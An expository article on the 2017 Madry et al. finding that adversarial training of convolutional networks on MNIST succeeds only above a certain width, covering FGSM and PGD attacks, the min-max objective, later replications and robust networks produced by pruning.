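# Network size and adversarial robustness on MNIST: the sharp transition reported by Madry and colleagues

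## MNIST, adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters its input slightly to fool it. Ordinary neural networks have very little. The usual remedy is to train a network on altered inputs. When researchers tried this on images of handwritten digits in 2017, small networks learned nothing useful, while a network twice as wide as the largest one that failed classified about 90% of attacked images correctly. Robust classifiers may have to be large, or small ones may be capable of robustness but hard to train.

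### The digits and the network

MNIST consists of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 and 1 (full ink). Its creators scaled and centred the digits and released the collection with a 1998 paper on reading documents with neural networks. People recognise essentially all of the digits, and according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), researchers widely consider MNIST too easy for present-day work. That judgement applies to classifying images that nobody has tampered with.

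The networks are convolutional. Their first layers consist of filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and compute a weighted sum of the pixels beneath them. One filter can therefore detect, say, a vertical stroke wherever it occurs. A ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero, and max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, which halves the height and width. Two such rounds are followed by a fully connected layer, in which every unit takes all the remaining values as input. A final layer turns the result into ten probabilities, one per digit. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are all the weights in these layers plus a constant (a bias) for each filter and unit.

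*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts with a very small network of this kind, with 2 filters in the first layer, 4 in the second and 64 units in the fully connected layer. With filters of 5 by 5 pixels, and padding so that filtering does not shrink the image, the network has about 13,500 parameters, about 12,600 of them in the fully connected layer.

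### What the attacker may do

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Here, the size of a perturbation is its L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel. If the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is 0.3, the attacker may change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.3 in either direction, regardless of how many others change.

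Small changes can do so much damage because their effects add up across pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of m, an ε of 0.3 shifts the total by about 235m. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and an attack with an ε of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Convolutional networks do little better after ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues tested a larger version of the network described above, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4%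 under a one-step attack.

The 99.2% is the network's natural accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines the ideal version as the probability that the classifier gives the true label for all inputs within ε of the original. Nobody can try all of those inputs, so a measurement with a particular attack gives only an upper bound, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) stresses. The definition also requires the answer to be correct, not just unchanged. A network that calls every image a 1 gives the same answer under any attack, but its robust accuracy is only the share of 1s in the test set, about a tenth.

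A budget of 0.3 is large. The usual figure for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, is 0.031. Goodfellow and colleagues justified large budgets on MNIST because nearly every pixel is close to 0 or 1 and records "ink" or "no ink", so a moderate shift should leave the digit legible. But an attacker can use a budget of 0.3 to raise the background to 0.3 and lower the ink to 0.7, which removes 60% of the contrast, and can also change some parts of the image more than others. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered images so that people would see a different digit. Within 0.3, their automated method made human labellers switch to a different digit for 21% of images, and alterations by hand did so for 26%. At 0.4 the figures were 37% and 88%. A budget of 0.3 is therefore already near the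 limit of what a classifier can reasonably be expected to handle.

At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any digit into the same uniformly grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5, since pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier must then give the same answer whatever the original digit was. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) gives the calculation for two equally common classes, where no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy at this budget. Mądry and colleagues used this point to dispute an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. No classifier can achieve that, so the attack in that report must have been too weak.

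### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. The loss, written L, is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the true label (here, minus the logarithm of that probability). To train for robustness, Mądry and colleagues let an attacker move first:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of { max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

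Here θ stands for all the parameters and δ for the perturbation. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most while the parameters stay fixed. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no perturbation of that image within the budget can fool the network, even one found by an attack not yet invented.

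For a network, no formula gives the inner maximum, so attackers approximate it with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it raises or lowers the loss, and how fast. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the signs and spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

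Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The clipping returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range, and keeps all pixels between 0 and 1. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues ran 40 steps of 0.01 from a random point within the budget. (The name is a little off. The attack climbs the loss, and Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, points out that the version in common use is really several steps of FGSM.)

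A two-pixel image illustrates both. The classifier computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The image is (0.7, 0.2), and its true label is "yes". Its score is 1.2, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.77 for "yes", and the loss is 0.26. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (−0.69, +0.46), with signs (−1, +1), so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second increases the loss.

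FGSM with a budget of 0.3 moves the image to (0.4, 0.5). The score falls to −0.3, the answer flips to "no", and the loss rises to 0.85.

For PGD, suppose the random starting point is (0.45, 0.3), where the score is 0.25 and the answer is still "yes", and the step size is 0.1. The signs are the same, so the first step leads to (0.35, 0.4). But the first pixel cannot go below 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so clipping gives (0.4, 0.4), where the score is −0.1 and the answer is wrong. A second step, again with clipping, gives (0.4, 0.5), the same point as FGSM.

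FGSM and PGD agree here because the score is linear, so the gradient's signs are the same everywhere and FGSM finds the exact maximum. In a neural network the signs can change along the way, and a single long step may overshoot. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM at large budgets adapted to its narrow set of perturbations and had no robustness to PGD.

### One round of adversarial training

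Adversarial training alternates between the inner and outer problems. One round goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a short distance against that gradient, discard the attacked images, and draw the next batch.

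The attack in step 2 has to be run again each round, because perturbations that caused errors with the previous weights may not do so with the current ones. With 40 attack steps, each round therefore takes 41 gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

In the two-pixel example, the attacked image (0.4, 0.5) has a loss of 0.85. A training step of size 0.1 changes the weights from 3 and −2 to about 3.02 and −1.97, and the constant from −0.5 to −0.44. This lowers the loss at the attacked image to 0.81. The same perturbation is still the most damaging one for the new weights, so the worst-case loss also falls to 0.81.

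### Danskin's theorem

Training is supposed to lower the loss at the worst perturbation, but Step 3 treats the attacked image as fixed, even though the worst perturbation may change when the weights do. Danskin's theorem (1966) gives conditions under which this simplification is valid. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at weights θ and perturbation δ, and φ(θ) for its maximum over all permitted δ. Suppose that g has a gradient in θ that is continuous in both θ and δ, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then the gradient of φ at θ equals the gradient of g with respect to θ at (θ, δ*). Roughly, a tiny change in the weights either leaves the worst perturbation where it was or shifts it too little to matter, so one can find the worst perturbation first and differentiate afterwards.

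Real networks violate these conditions in several ways. The mildest concerns smoothness: ReLUs and max-pooling put kinks in the loss, where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks occupy no volume, so that training should practically never land on one. (Some textbook versions of the theorem also require the loss to be convex in the weights. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, use such a version in their lecture notes and concede that it does not directly apply to deep networks.)

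A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the worst perturbation. Training on that perturbation lowers the loss there but guarantees nothing about others. The evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, though they could have missed an isolated higher maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) includes a case in which a suboptimal perturbation yields a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

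Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, even if several perturbations tie, provided that the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Cevher gives a simple counterexample in which the "weight" is a single number x, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is xδ, so the worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0 every δ is equally bad, so we can pick δ = 1. The gradient with respect to x is then 1, and the recommended step makes x negative, which raises |x| from its minimum. Mądry and colleagues had proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

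How much this matters for training is less clear. Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines several perturbations to find a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10, it improved robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth units and without batch normalization, a common rescaling of values between layers. For networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, plain PGD training still did better, and they report that current theory cannot explain why. The theorem therefore motivates adversarial training but does not guarantee that it works, and the case for the method is mostly that it often does.

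### Existence, trainability and generalization

Suppose that adversarial training of a small network fails. Before concluding anything about its size, one has to separate three questions.

A classifier can label attacked MNIST images correctly, at least for the images in the dataset. Yang and colleagues measured the L-infinity distance between training images of different digits and found a minimum of 0.737. Perturbing two images by up to 0.3 each can close a gap of at most 0.6, so no perturbed training image can coincide with a perturbed image of another digit. A classifier that picks the digit whose training images lie nearest is therefore right on every attacked training image. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a special two-layer network can implement this rule with one hidden unit per training image. For MNIST that means 60,000 units,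 each storing 784 numbers, or 47 million numbers in all. The separation of the images does not establish whether any setting of a convolutional network's 13,500 parameters would also classify attacked images correctly.

Trainability is the question of whether training finds weights that make a network robust, if such weights exist. Goodfellow and colleagues distinguished between the existence of a robust network and its trainability in 2014. A network with enough hidden units can represent practically any function, including robust ones, but a training algorithm is not guaranteed to find one.

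Weights that work on the training set may not generalize to images outside it. The nearest-image rule, for example, can fail on a new 7 that lies far from every 7 in the training set. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in networks trained for robustness on some image datasets, and they attributed part of the gap to current training methods.

A single small network with high robust accuracy on the test set would show that a network of that size can be robust, however its weights were found. Failed training runs, however many, cannot show that no such network exists, because the training procedure may be at fault.

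## The 2017 experiment: robust accuracy against network width

To find out how adversarial training depends on network size, Mądry and colleagues took a small convolutional network and doubled the width of its hidden layers four times. They trained each of the five networks in three ways: on unaltered digits (natural training), on digits attacked with FGSM, and on digits attacked with PGD. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.3. They then measured the accuracy of every trained network on unaltered test images, under FGSM and under PGD.

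### Five sizes of one network

The capacity scale, w, takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. At scale w, the first layer has 2w filters, the second has 4w, and the fully connected layer has 64w units. Nothing else changes. Scale 16 therefore has 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. Mądry and colleagues used this network for their main MNIST results.

The paper does not give the filter size. The same researchers ran *MNIST Challenge* (2017), a public contest to fool their largest network, and released its code, which uses 5 by 5 pixel filters with padding. Assuming the smaller networks used the same filters, the parameter counts at each scale are as follows.

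- Each of the 2w filters in the first layer has 25 weights and a bias, for a total of 52w.
- Each of the 4w filters in the second layer takes input from all 2w filters of the first, so it has 25 × 2w weights and a bias. That makes 200w² + 4w.
- Two rounds of pooling shrink the image from 28 by 28 to 7 by 7, which leaves 7 × 7 × 4w = 196w values. Each of the 64w fully connected units has a weight for every one of these values and a bias, which adds 12,544w² + 64w.
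- The ten outputs add 640w + 10.

The sum is 12,744w² + 760w + 10.

| Scale | Filters and units | First layer | Second layer | Fully connected layer | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 64 | 52 | 204 | 12,608 | 650 | 13,514 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 128 | 104 | 808 | 50,304 | 1,290 | 52,506 |
| 4 | 8, 16, 256 | 208 | 3,216 | 200,960 | 2,570 | 206,954 |
| 8 | 16, 32, 512 | 416 | 12,832 | 803,328 | 5,130 | 821,706 |
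| 16 | 32, 64, 1,024 | 832 | 51,264 | 3,212,288 | 10,250 | 3,274,634 |

Doubling the width almost quadruples the number of parameters, because the largest terms grow with the square of the width. The largest network has 242 times as many parameters as the smallest.

At scale 4, the fully connected layer holds 97% of the parameters, and the two convolutional layers together hold 3,424, or less than 2%. The assumption about filter size therefore has little effect on the total parameter count, which would be about 1% lower with 3-by-3 filters.

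An early draft by Mądry and colleagues gives the smallest network 8 fully connected units and sets the budget at 0.1, while later versions of the paper give 64 units and 0.3. Only the later description fits the rest of the paper, since 16 × 64 is 1,024 and 16 × 8 is 128. With 8 units, the scale-4 network would have had about 29,000 parameters, a seventh of the number in the table.

### The jump between scales 2 and 4

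Mądry and colleagues published the MNIST results of this experiment only as curves. On the curve for networks trained and attacked with PGD, robust accuracy is about 10% at scales 1 and 2, about 90% at scale 4 and about 95% at scale 16. These readings could be off by a few percentage points. The 95% is probably a little high, unless the plot shows a different run, because the paper's main results give 93.2% for a network of the largest size against PGD with 40 steps.

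Bubeck and Sellke were the ones who called this curve a "sharp transition", in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), where they compared it with their own theorem. They read the plot as showing that robust accuracy rose from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then to roughly 95% at around 3 million. Mądry and colleagues had described the failure of the small networks but had not named a threshold.

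Mądry and colleagues report that training at scales 1 and 2 produced a constant classifier, a network that gives the same digit for every image, which accounts for the 10% score. Ye, Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment at scale 1 (*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, 2019) and got 11.35% with and without an attack, which is exactly the share of 1s in the test set. The small networks thus lost their accuracy on unaltered images as well. At scale 16 that accuracy was only slightly lower after PGD training than after natural training, at 98.8% against 99.2%.

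The experiment locates the jump only to within a fourfold range of network sizes, since scale 2 failed with 52,506 parameters and scale 4 succeeded with 206,954. The 200,000 that Bubeck and Sellke quote is the size of the smallest network that worked. The experiment did not include a network at scale 3, which would have had 6 filters, 12 filters and 192 units, for about 117,000 parameters. It might have failed like scale 2 or done as well as scale 4. If it had landed in between, at 50% for example, the transition would look much less sharp.

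The role of chance is also unknown, because training starts from random weights and two runs of the same network can end differently. The paper reports no repeated runs at each scale, so we can't tell from the curve whether a scale-2 network always fails or just usually does. At scale 4, a single success is enough to show that a network of that size can be trained to be robust.

### Natural training at each size

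Mądry and colleagues noted that natural training could have made the same small networks accurate on unaltered digits, and Ye and colleagues measured 98.25% natural accuracy at scale 1, the smallest of the five sizes. The largest network reached 99.2%, so a 242-fold increase in parameters raised natural accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Mądry and colleagues found that widening a naturally trained network improved its accuracy under one-step attacks, which they reported under the heading "Capacity alone helps". The gain was larger for smaller budgets, but natural training did not make these networks robust. At a budget of 0.3, the largest one still classified only 6.4% of FGSM-attacked images correctly, fewer than a classifier that always predicts the same digit would.

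Network size also affected how well attacks transfer from one network to another. An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can train a similar network, attack that one, and try the resulting images on the target. Mądry and colleagues found that these transferred attacks became less effective as the networks grew and as the attack used in training became stronger. They attributed this to differences in the gradients. When two networks were trained separately, their gradients for the same image were less similar if the networks were larger, so a perturbation computed for one was less likely to fool the other.

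### FGSM training and label leaking

The networks trained on FGSM-attacked digits had no robustness to PGD. They did well under FGSM but poorly on unaltered images, which is odd because unaltered images are supposed to be easier to classify.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already seen this pattern on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and called it label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Their network classified FGSM-attacked photographs much more accurately than the originals. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss for the true label, so which pixels it brightens or darkens depends on that label. For example, it changes an image of a 3 in the direction that makes it look less like a 3 to the network. Because the change is always a single step of the same size, the network can learn to recognise it and use it to identify the digit.

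Kurakin and colleagues defined a label as leaked for an image if the network classifies the attacked version correctly when the attack used the true label, but wrongly when it did not. They found that the effect disappeared for attacks that do not use the true label. It also disappeared for multi-step attacks, presumably because many small steps produce perturbations that are more varied and harder to predict. They also checked an MNIST classifier that Goodfellow had trained on FGSM images in 2014 and found at most 79 leaks among 10,000 test images, at a budget of 0.3. That was too few to push accuracy on attacked images above accuracy on clean ones, which is why nobody had noticed the leaking earlier.

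A one-pixel example shows how FGSM training can make a network resist FGSM but leave it vulnerable to PGD. Suppose the loss is 1 at the original image, rises to 2 when the pixel is brightened by 0.1, and then falls to 0 at 0.3. Because the loss at first rises with brightness, FGSM brightens the pixel by the full 0.3, where the loss is lower than at the original image. PGD, starting from the original image with steps of 0.01, climbs to the peak and stays there, with a loss of about 2. FGSM training doesn't correct this weakness, because the loss on the FGSM image is already 0.

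Mądry and colleagues reported exact numbers only for CIFAR-10. The smaller of two FGSM-trained networks scored 87.4% on unaltered images, 90.9% against FGSM attacks and 0.0% against PGD attacks.

Their interpretation changed between versions of the paper. In the early draft, which used a budget of 0.1, they reported that FGSM training gave some robustness to multi-step attacks when the budget was small, and they took label leaking as a sign of insufficient capacity. In the later versions, which use a budget of 0.3, they explain it by the narrow set of images FGSM produces, which a network can fit. The two findings on robustness are compatible, because the loss is often close to linear within a small budget, and FGSM then finds nearly the same perturbation as PGD. Mądry and colleagues dropped the claim about capacity, and the one-pixel example suggests why. A loss curve with a peak in the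 middle is no simpler than one without, so a large network can end up with one too.

### The final adversarial loss

Mądry and colleagues also plotted each network's final loss on the attacked images it was trained on. For a fixed attack, this loss fell as the networks grew. In his talk slides, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry showed the accuracy and loss curves for PGD training together and concluded that a network needs enough capacity for the final loss to be small.

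A small loss matters because it limits the number of errors. If a network misclassifies an image, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least ln 2, or 0.69. When the average loss on attacked training images is L, the network can therefore misclassify at most a fraction L/0.69 of them. An average loss of 0.01 leaves room for errors on at most 1.4% of the images. (This covers only the perturbations that the attack actually found.)

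A network whose output does not depend on the image can do no better than give each digit a probability equal to its frequency, about a tenth, for a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3. An accurate network without robustness has a higher loss on attacked images. At scale 1, the naturally trained network of Ye and colleagues got every attacked image wrong, and such networks tend to be confidently wrong. If the attack lowers the probability of the true label to one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9. PGD training counts only the loss on attacked images, so by that measure the constant classifier is better than a non-robust network that classifies 98% of unaltered digits correctly.

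This explains why small networks gave up accuracy they could easily have had. Mądry and colleagues wrote that small capacity forces training to sacrifice performance on natural images for the sake of any robustness at all. The calculation shows why training would favor the constant classifier over an accurate but fragile one, but not whether small capacity forces a choice between those two, since a small network that was both accurate and robust would have a lower loss than either.

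Capacity is no longer the obstacle for large networks. In the conference version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that their main MNIST network classified all of its training images correctly under PGD, so its errors on attacked test images were failures to generalize. The rise in robust accuracy from about 90% at scale 4 to about 95% at scale 16 may have a different cause from the jump before it.

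### Why robust boundaries may need larger networks

Mądry and colleagues explained the need for capacity with a three-panel sketch. In the first panel, a straight line separates two groups of points. In the second, each point has a square around it containing every position an attacker can move it to, and the line cuts through some of the squares. In the third, a winding boundary passes between the squares. The straight line is enough to classify the original points correctly, but robustness requires the winding boundary, which they argued takes a stronger classifier.

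The sketch has no numbers, but a version with three two-pixel images is easy to check. Suppose the attacker's budget is 0.1. The images (0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.3) belong to class A, and (0.5, 0.45) belongs to class B. The line x₂ = 0.4 separates the classes, but no line separates them robustly. The attacker can move the two A images to (0.2, 0.35) and (0.8, 0.35), and the B image to (0.5, 0.35), halfway between them. A linear classifier that assigns both ends of a segment to A also assigns the midpoint to A, so it must misclassify at least one of the three moved images.

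The squares themselves do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists. One that works needs two hidden ReLU units:

answer B if ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2) + ReLU(0.8 − x₁ − x₂) < 0.075

The sum is at most 0.05 wherever the attacker moves the B image within the budget, and at least 0.1 wherever the attacker moves the A images. The boundary is a wedge that dips down between the two A images to include the square around the B image. A network with a single hidden ReLU unit cannot reproduce this wedge, because its own boundary is a straight line. Robustness on these three images therefore requires a larger network, however well the smaller one is trained.

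The mechanism that Mądry and colleagues proposed is sound, but the example doesn't show how much it matters for MNIST. Robustness took two hidden units in the example, and the smallest MNIST network already has 64, plus its filters. The mechanism explains the jump only if the boundary between attacked digits is too complicated for a network with 52,506 parameters but not for one with 206,954. Neither the sketch nor the experiment measured how complicated that boundary is. Mądry and colleagues also found that the first layer of their largest network had learned to threshold pixel values, while other weights tended to be sparser, which suggests that a robust solution for MNIST can be fairly simple.

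The year before, Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on multi-step attacks on ImageNet, gained no robustness, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that the same training procedure failed at scales 1 and 2 but worked at scale 4. This is much stronger evidence that size matters than the ImageNet failure alone, though it does not establish why the larger network was needed.

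### What the loss curve can and cannot bound

Let v(w) be the lowest worst-case loss that any setting of the weights achieves at scale w. This is the optimal value of the min-max problem, and Mądry and colleagues pointed out that it depends only on the architecture when the set of perturbations is fixed. It cannot increase with w, because a wider network can copy a narrower one by setting the weights of its extra filters and units to zero.

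The experiment measured the loss of the weights that training found, which can be higher than v(w) but not lower, apart from any error in the attack. If training reaches a small loss at scale 4, v(4) must therefore be small too. But a final loss of about 2.3 at scale 2 shows only that v(2) is at most about 2.3, which was already clear because any of these networks can reach that loss by ignoring its input.

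In the introduction to their paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote that networks need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, and took this as showing that robust boundaries can be significantly more complicated. They are more careful when describing the experiment itself, where they call capacity "crucial for robustness, as well as for the ability to successfully train" against strong attacks. This makes two claims, one about v(w) and one about training, and the curves would look the same if only the second were true. Mądry's slides list smaller models among the directions for further work, so he does not seem to have regarded scale 4 as a strict minimum.

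The experiment also doesn't show which part of the network was too small, because Mądry and colleagues widened all the layers together. Between scales 2 and 4, the network gained 154,448 parameters, 150,656 of them in the fully connected layer. The number of filters also doubled, from 4 to 8 in the first layer and from 8 to 16 in the second. The result could mean that the network needs about 200,000 parameters in total. But if 4 filters in the first layer are too few to pick out strokes from an attacked image, the relevant increase would be the 104 parameters added to that layer, and the total would matter very little. Widening one layer at a time would have distinguished these cases.

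## Repetitions of the experiment, and small robust networks made by pruning

In 2019, Ye and colleagues trained networks on MNIST in the same five sizes that Mądry and colleagues had used, with the same budget of 0.3 and the same 40-step PGD attack. They published exact figures, whereas Mądry and colleagues had shown only curves. They also produced networks of scales 1 and 2 in other ways, and several of these were robust.

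### The five sizes trained directly

Each cell below gives natural accuracy and then robust accuracy under PGD, in percent, as Ye and colleagues measured them.

| Scale | Adversarial training | Natural training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.25 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 98.72 / 0.00 |
| 4 | 98.15 / 91.38 | 99.07 / 0.00 |
| 8 | 98.85 / 93.51 | 99.20 / 0.00 |
| 16 | 99.02 / 94.65 | 99.31 / 0.00 |

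The jump occurs between scales 2 and 4, as in the original experiment. The 95% in the original plot looked a little high, and the 94.65% at scale 16 makes it more believable.

The 11.35% is again the share of 1s in the test set. The networks settle on 1 because the best constant output matches each digit's share of the training images, and 1 is the most common digit there (6,742 of 60,000 images). A network stuck on any other digit would score between 8.9% and 10.3%. An accuracy of exactly 11.35%, with and without an attack, is therefore a reliable sign that training has collapsed to the constant classifier.

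Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, ran another width sweep on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. Their networks have the same layout and also double in width, but start with a half-size network of 1 filter, 2 filters and 32 units. Kim and Wang trained each network on unaltered digits before training it adversarially. They made 500 passes through the training images, compared with Ye and colleagues' 83, and used a different training attack, with 10 steps of 0.05. Ordinary adversarial training still collapsed at the half-size network and at scales 1 and 2, but at no larger size. So the threshold does not depend on the details of one laboratory's code, and starting from a network that already classifies digits well does not remove it.

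Kim and Wang then limited the attack during training. They left images that the network already misclassified unaltered, and for all other images they stopped the attack just before the probability of the true label fell below a threshold c. When c is 0, the attack never stops early, so the method differs from ordinary adversarial training only in leaving misclassified images unaltered. This change alone prevented collapse at scales 1 and 2, and only the half-size network still collapsed. With c between 0.1 and 0.9, no network collapsed.

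A network that has not collapsed may still have little robustness, and Kim and Wang show robust accuracy by size only as curves. They also designed the method to favor natural accuracy when a network cannot achieve both natural and robust accuracy. But if a small change to the training procedure moves the point of collapse without changing the networks, the collapse cannot be a reliable measure of what those networks can represent.

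### Size sweeps without adversarial training

Two other studies varied the size of MNIST networks and found that larger ones were more robust. Both have been cited in support of the 2017 result, but neither can test the sharp transition.

Borji (2022) describes *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* as a replication. Borji trained 26 convolutional networks, with roughly ten thousand to a million parameters, five times each and attacked them with FGSM and 20-step PGD. The score, an average of accuracy on unaltered and attacked images, rose roughly linearly with the number of parameters and then levelled off, though some large networks did worse than smaller ones. When Borji divided the scores by accuracy on unaltered images, to check whether the larger networks were simply better classifiers, the trend weakened but did not disappear.

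Borji points out that all 26 networks had only natural training. The jump is a change in the outcome of adversarial training, so it can't be found or ruled out without adversarial training. Natural training doesn't collapse at these sizes, and the column of zeros in the table shows that it provides no robustness at any of them against PGD with a budget of 0.3. Borji's trend therefore presumably comes from smaller budgets and weaker attacks. Twenty PGD steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.16, about half of the budget in the original experiment. The 26 networks also differ in filter size and pooling, not only in size.

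Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, worried that earlier attacks had failed unnoticed and made large networks look more robust than they were. They trained ten widths of a fully connected network and ten of a convolutional one, and attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients. They also ran software that checks for known failures of gradient attacks, and it found none. Wider networks were again more robust.

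This addresses the worry about weak attacks, but Gupta and colleagues say adversarially trained networks are outside the scope of their article. They also limited the Euclidean size of the whole perturbation rather than the largest change to any pixel. Their sweep and Borji's extend Mądry and colleagues' finding that width had a modest effect after natural training.

### Pruning during adversarial training

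A small network can also come from a large one. Pruning removes weights or whole filters from a network, ideally those it can most easily do without. It would be simplest to finish adversarial training first and prune afterwards, but Ye and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than naturally trained ones, so there is less to throw away. They therefore pruned while training. The problem they set out to solve is the min-max objective with a limit added:

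minimize over θ the average worst-case loss, with at most αᵢ non-zero filters in layer i

Gradient descent cannot enforce this limit directly, because a count of filters does not change smoothly with the weights. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) instead keeps the ordinary weights θ, which can take any value, and a second copy z, which always satisfies the limit. A third set of numbers, u, accumulates the differences between the two. One round goes as follows.

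1. Attack a batch of images with PGD, using the weights θ.
2. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the attacked images plus a penalty, (ρ/2) · Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − zᵢ + uᵢ‖², which pulls θ towards the pruned copy. Ye and colleagues set ρ to 0.001.
3. Recompute the pruned copy. For each filter, add up the squares of its entries in θᵢ + uᵢ, keep the αᵢ filters with the largest totals, and set the others to zero.
4. Add θᵢ − zᵢ to uᵢ.

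Suppose a layer has two filters of one weight each, 0.8 and 0.3, and can keep only one filter. With u at zero, step 3 keeps the larger weight, so z is (0.8, 0). Step 4 then makes u (0, 0.3). In the next round, the penalty pulls the second weight past zero towards −0.3, and the pull gets stronger each round the weight stays positive.

But this choice can change. If the second filter matters for attacked images, minimizing the loss may keep its weight at 0.3 while the first filter's weight falls to 0.35. Step 3 then compares 0.35 with 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and keeps the second filter instead. By the end, θ and z should nearly agree, and the filters that are zero in z can be removed.

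This flexibility seems to matter when most of the network must be removed. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, Ye and colleagues found that pruning after training failed at high pruning rates, as did a simpler method of pruning during training, while ADMM worked in the same training time.

On MNIST, the pruned networks reached the following natural and robust accuracies, in percent.

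| Final scale | Pruned from scale 2 | Pruned from scale 4 | Pruned from scale 8 | Pruned from scale 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35 / 11.35 | 96.22 / 89.41 | 97.31 / 92.16 | 96.19 / 87.79 |
| 2 | | 97.68 / 91.77 | 98.31 / 93.93 | 98.07 / 89.95 |
| 4 | | | 98.87 / 94.27 | 98.87 / 94.77 |
| 8 | | | | 99.01 / 95.44 |

Direct training at scale 1 gave a constant classifier, but a network pruned from scale 8 to scale 1 classified 92.16% of attacked images correctly, slightly more than the directly trained network at scale 4. Robust networks therefore exist at scales 1 and 2, but direct training did not produce them.

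Pruning helps only if the original network has learned something. The network pruned from scale 2 ended as a constant classifier, as the scale 2 network itself was. Starting from scale 16, the largest network, gave worse results than starting from scale 8 at the two smallest sizes. Ye and colleagues report one figure per cell, with no measure of spread, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

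Size still helps a little with pruning. The best pruned networks reach robust accuracies of 92.16%, 93.93%, 94.77% and 95.44% at scales 1, 2, 4 and 8. This rise of about three percentage points is much smaller than the 80-point rise between scales 2 and 4 with direct training.

### How many parameters the pruned networks have

A network pruned to scale 1 has 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second. Its total size still depends mostly on the fully connected layer. Removing filters gives that layer fewer inputs but leaves its number of units unchanged.

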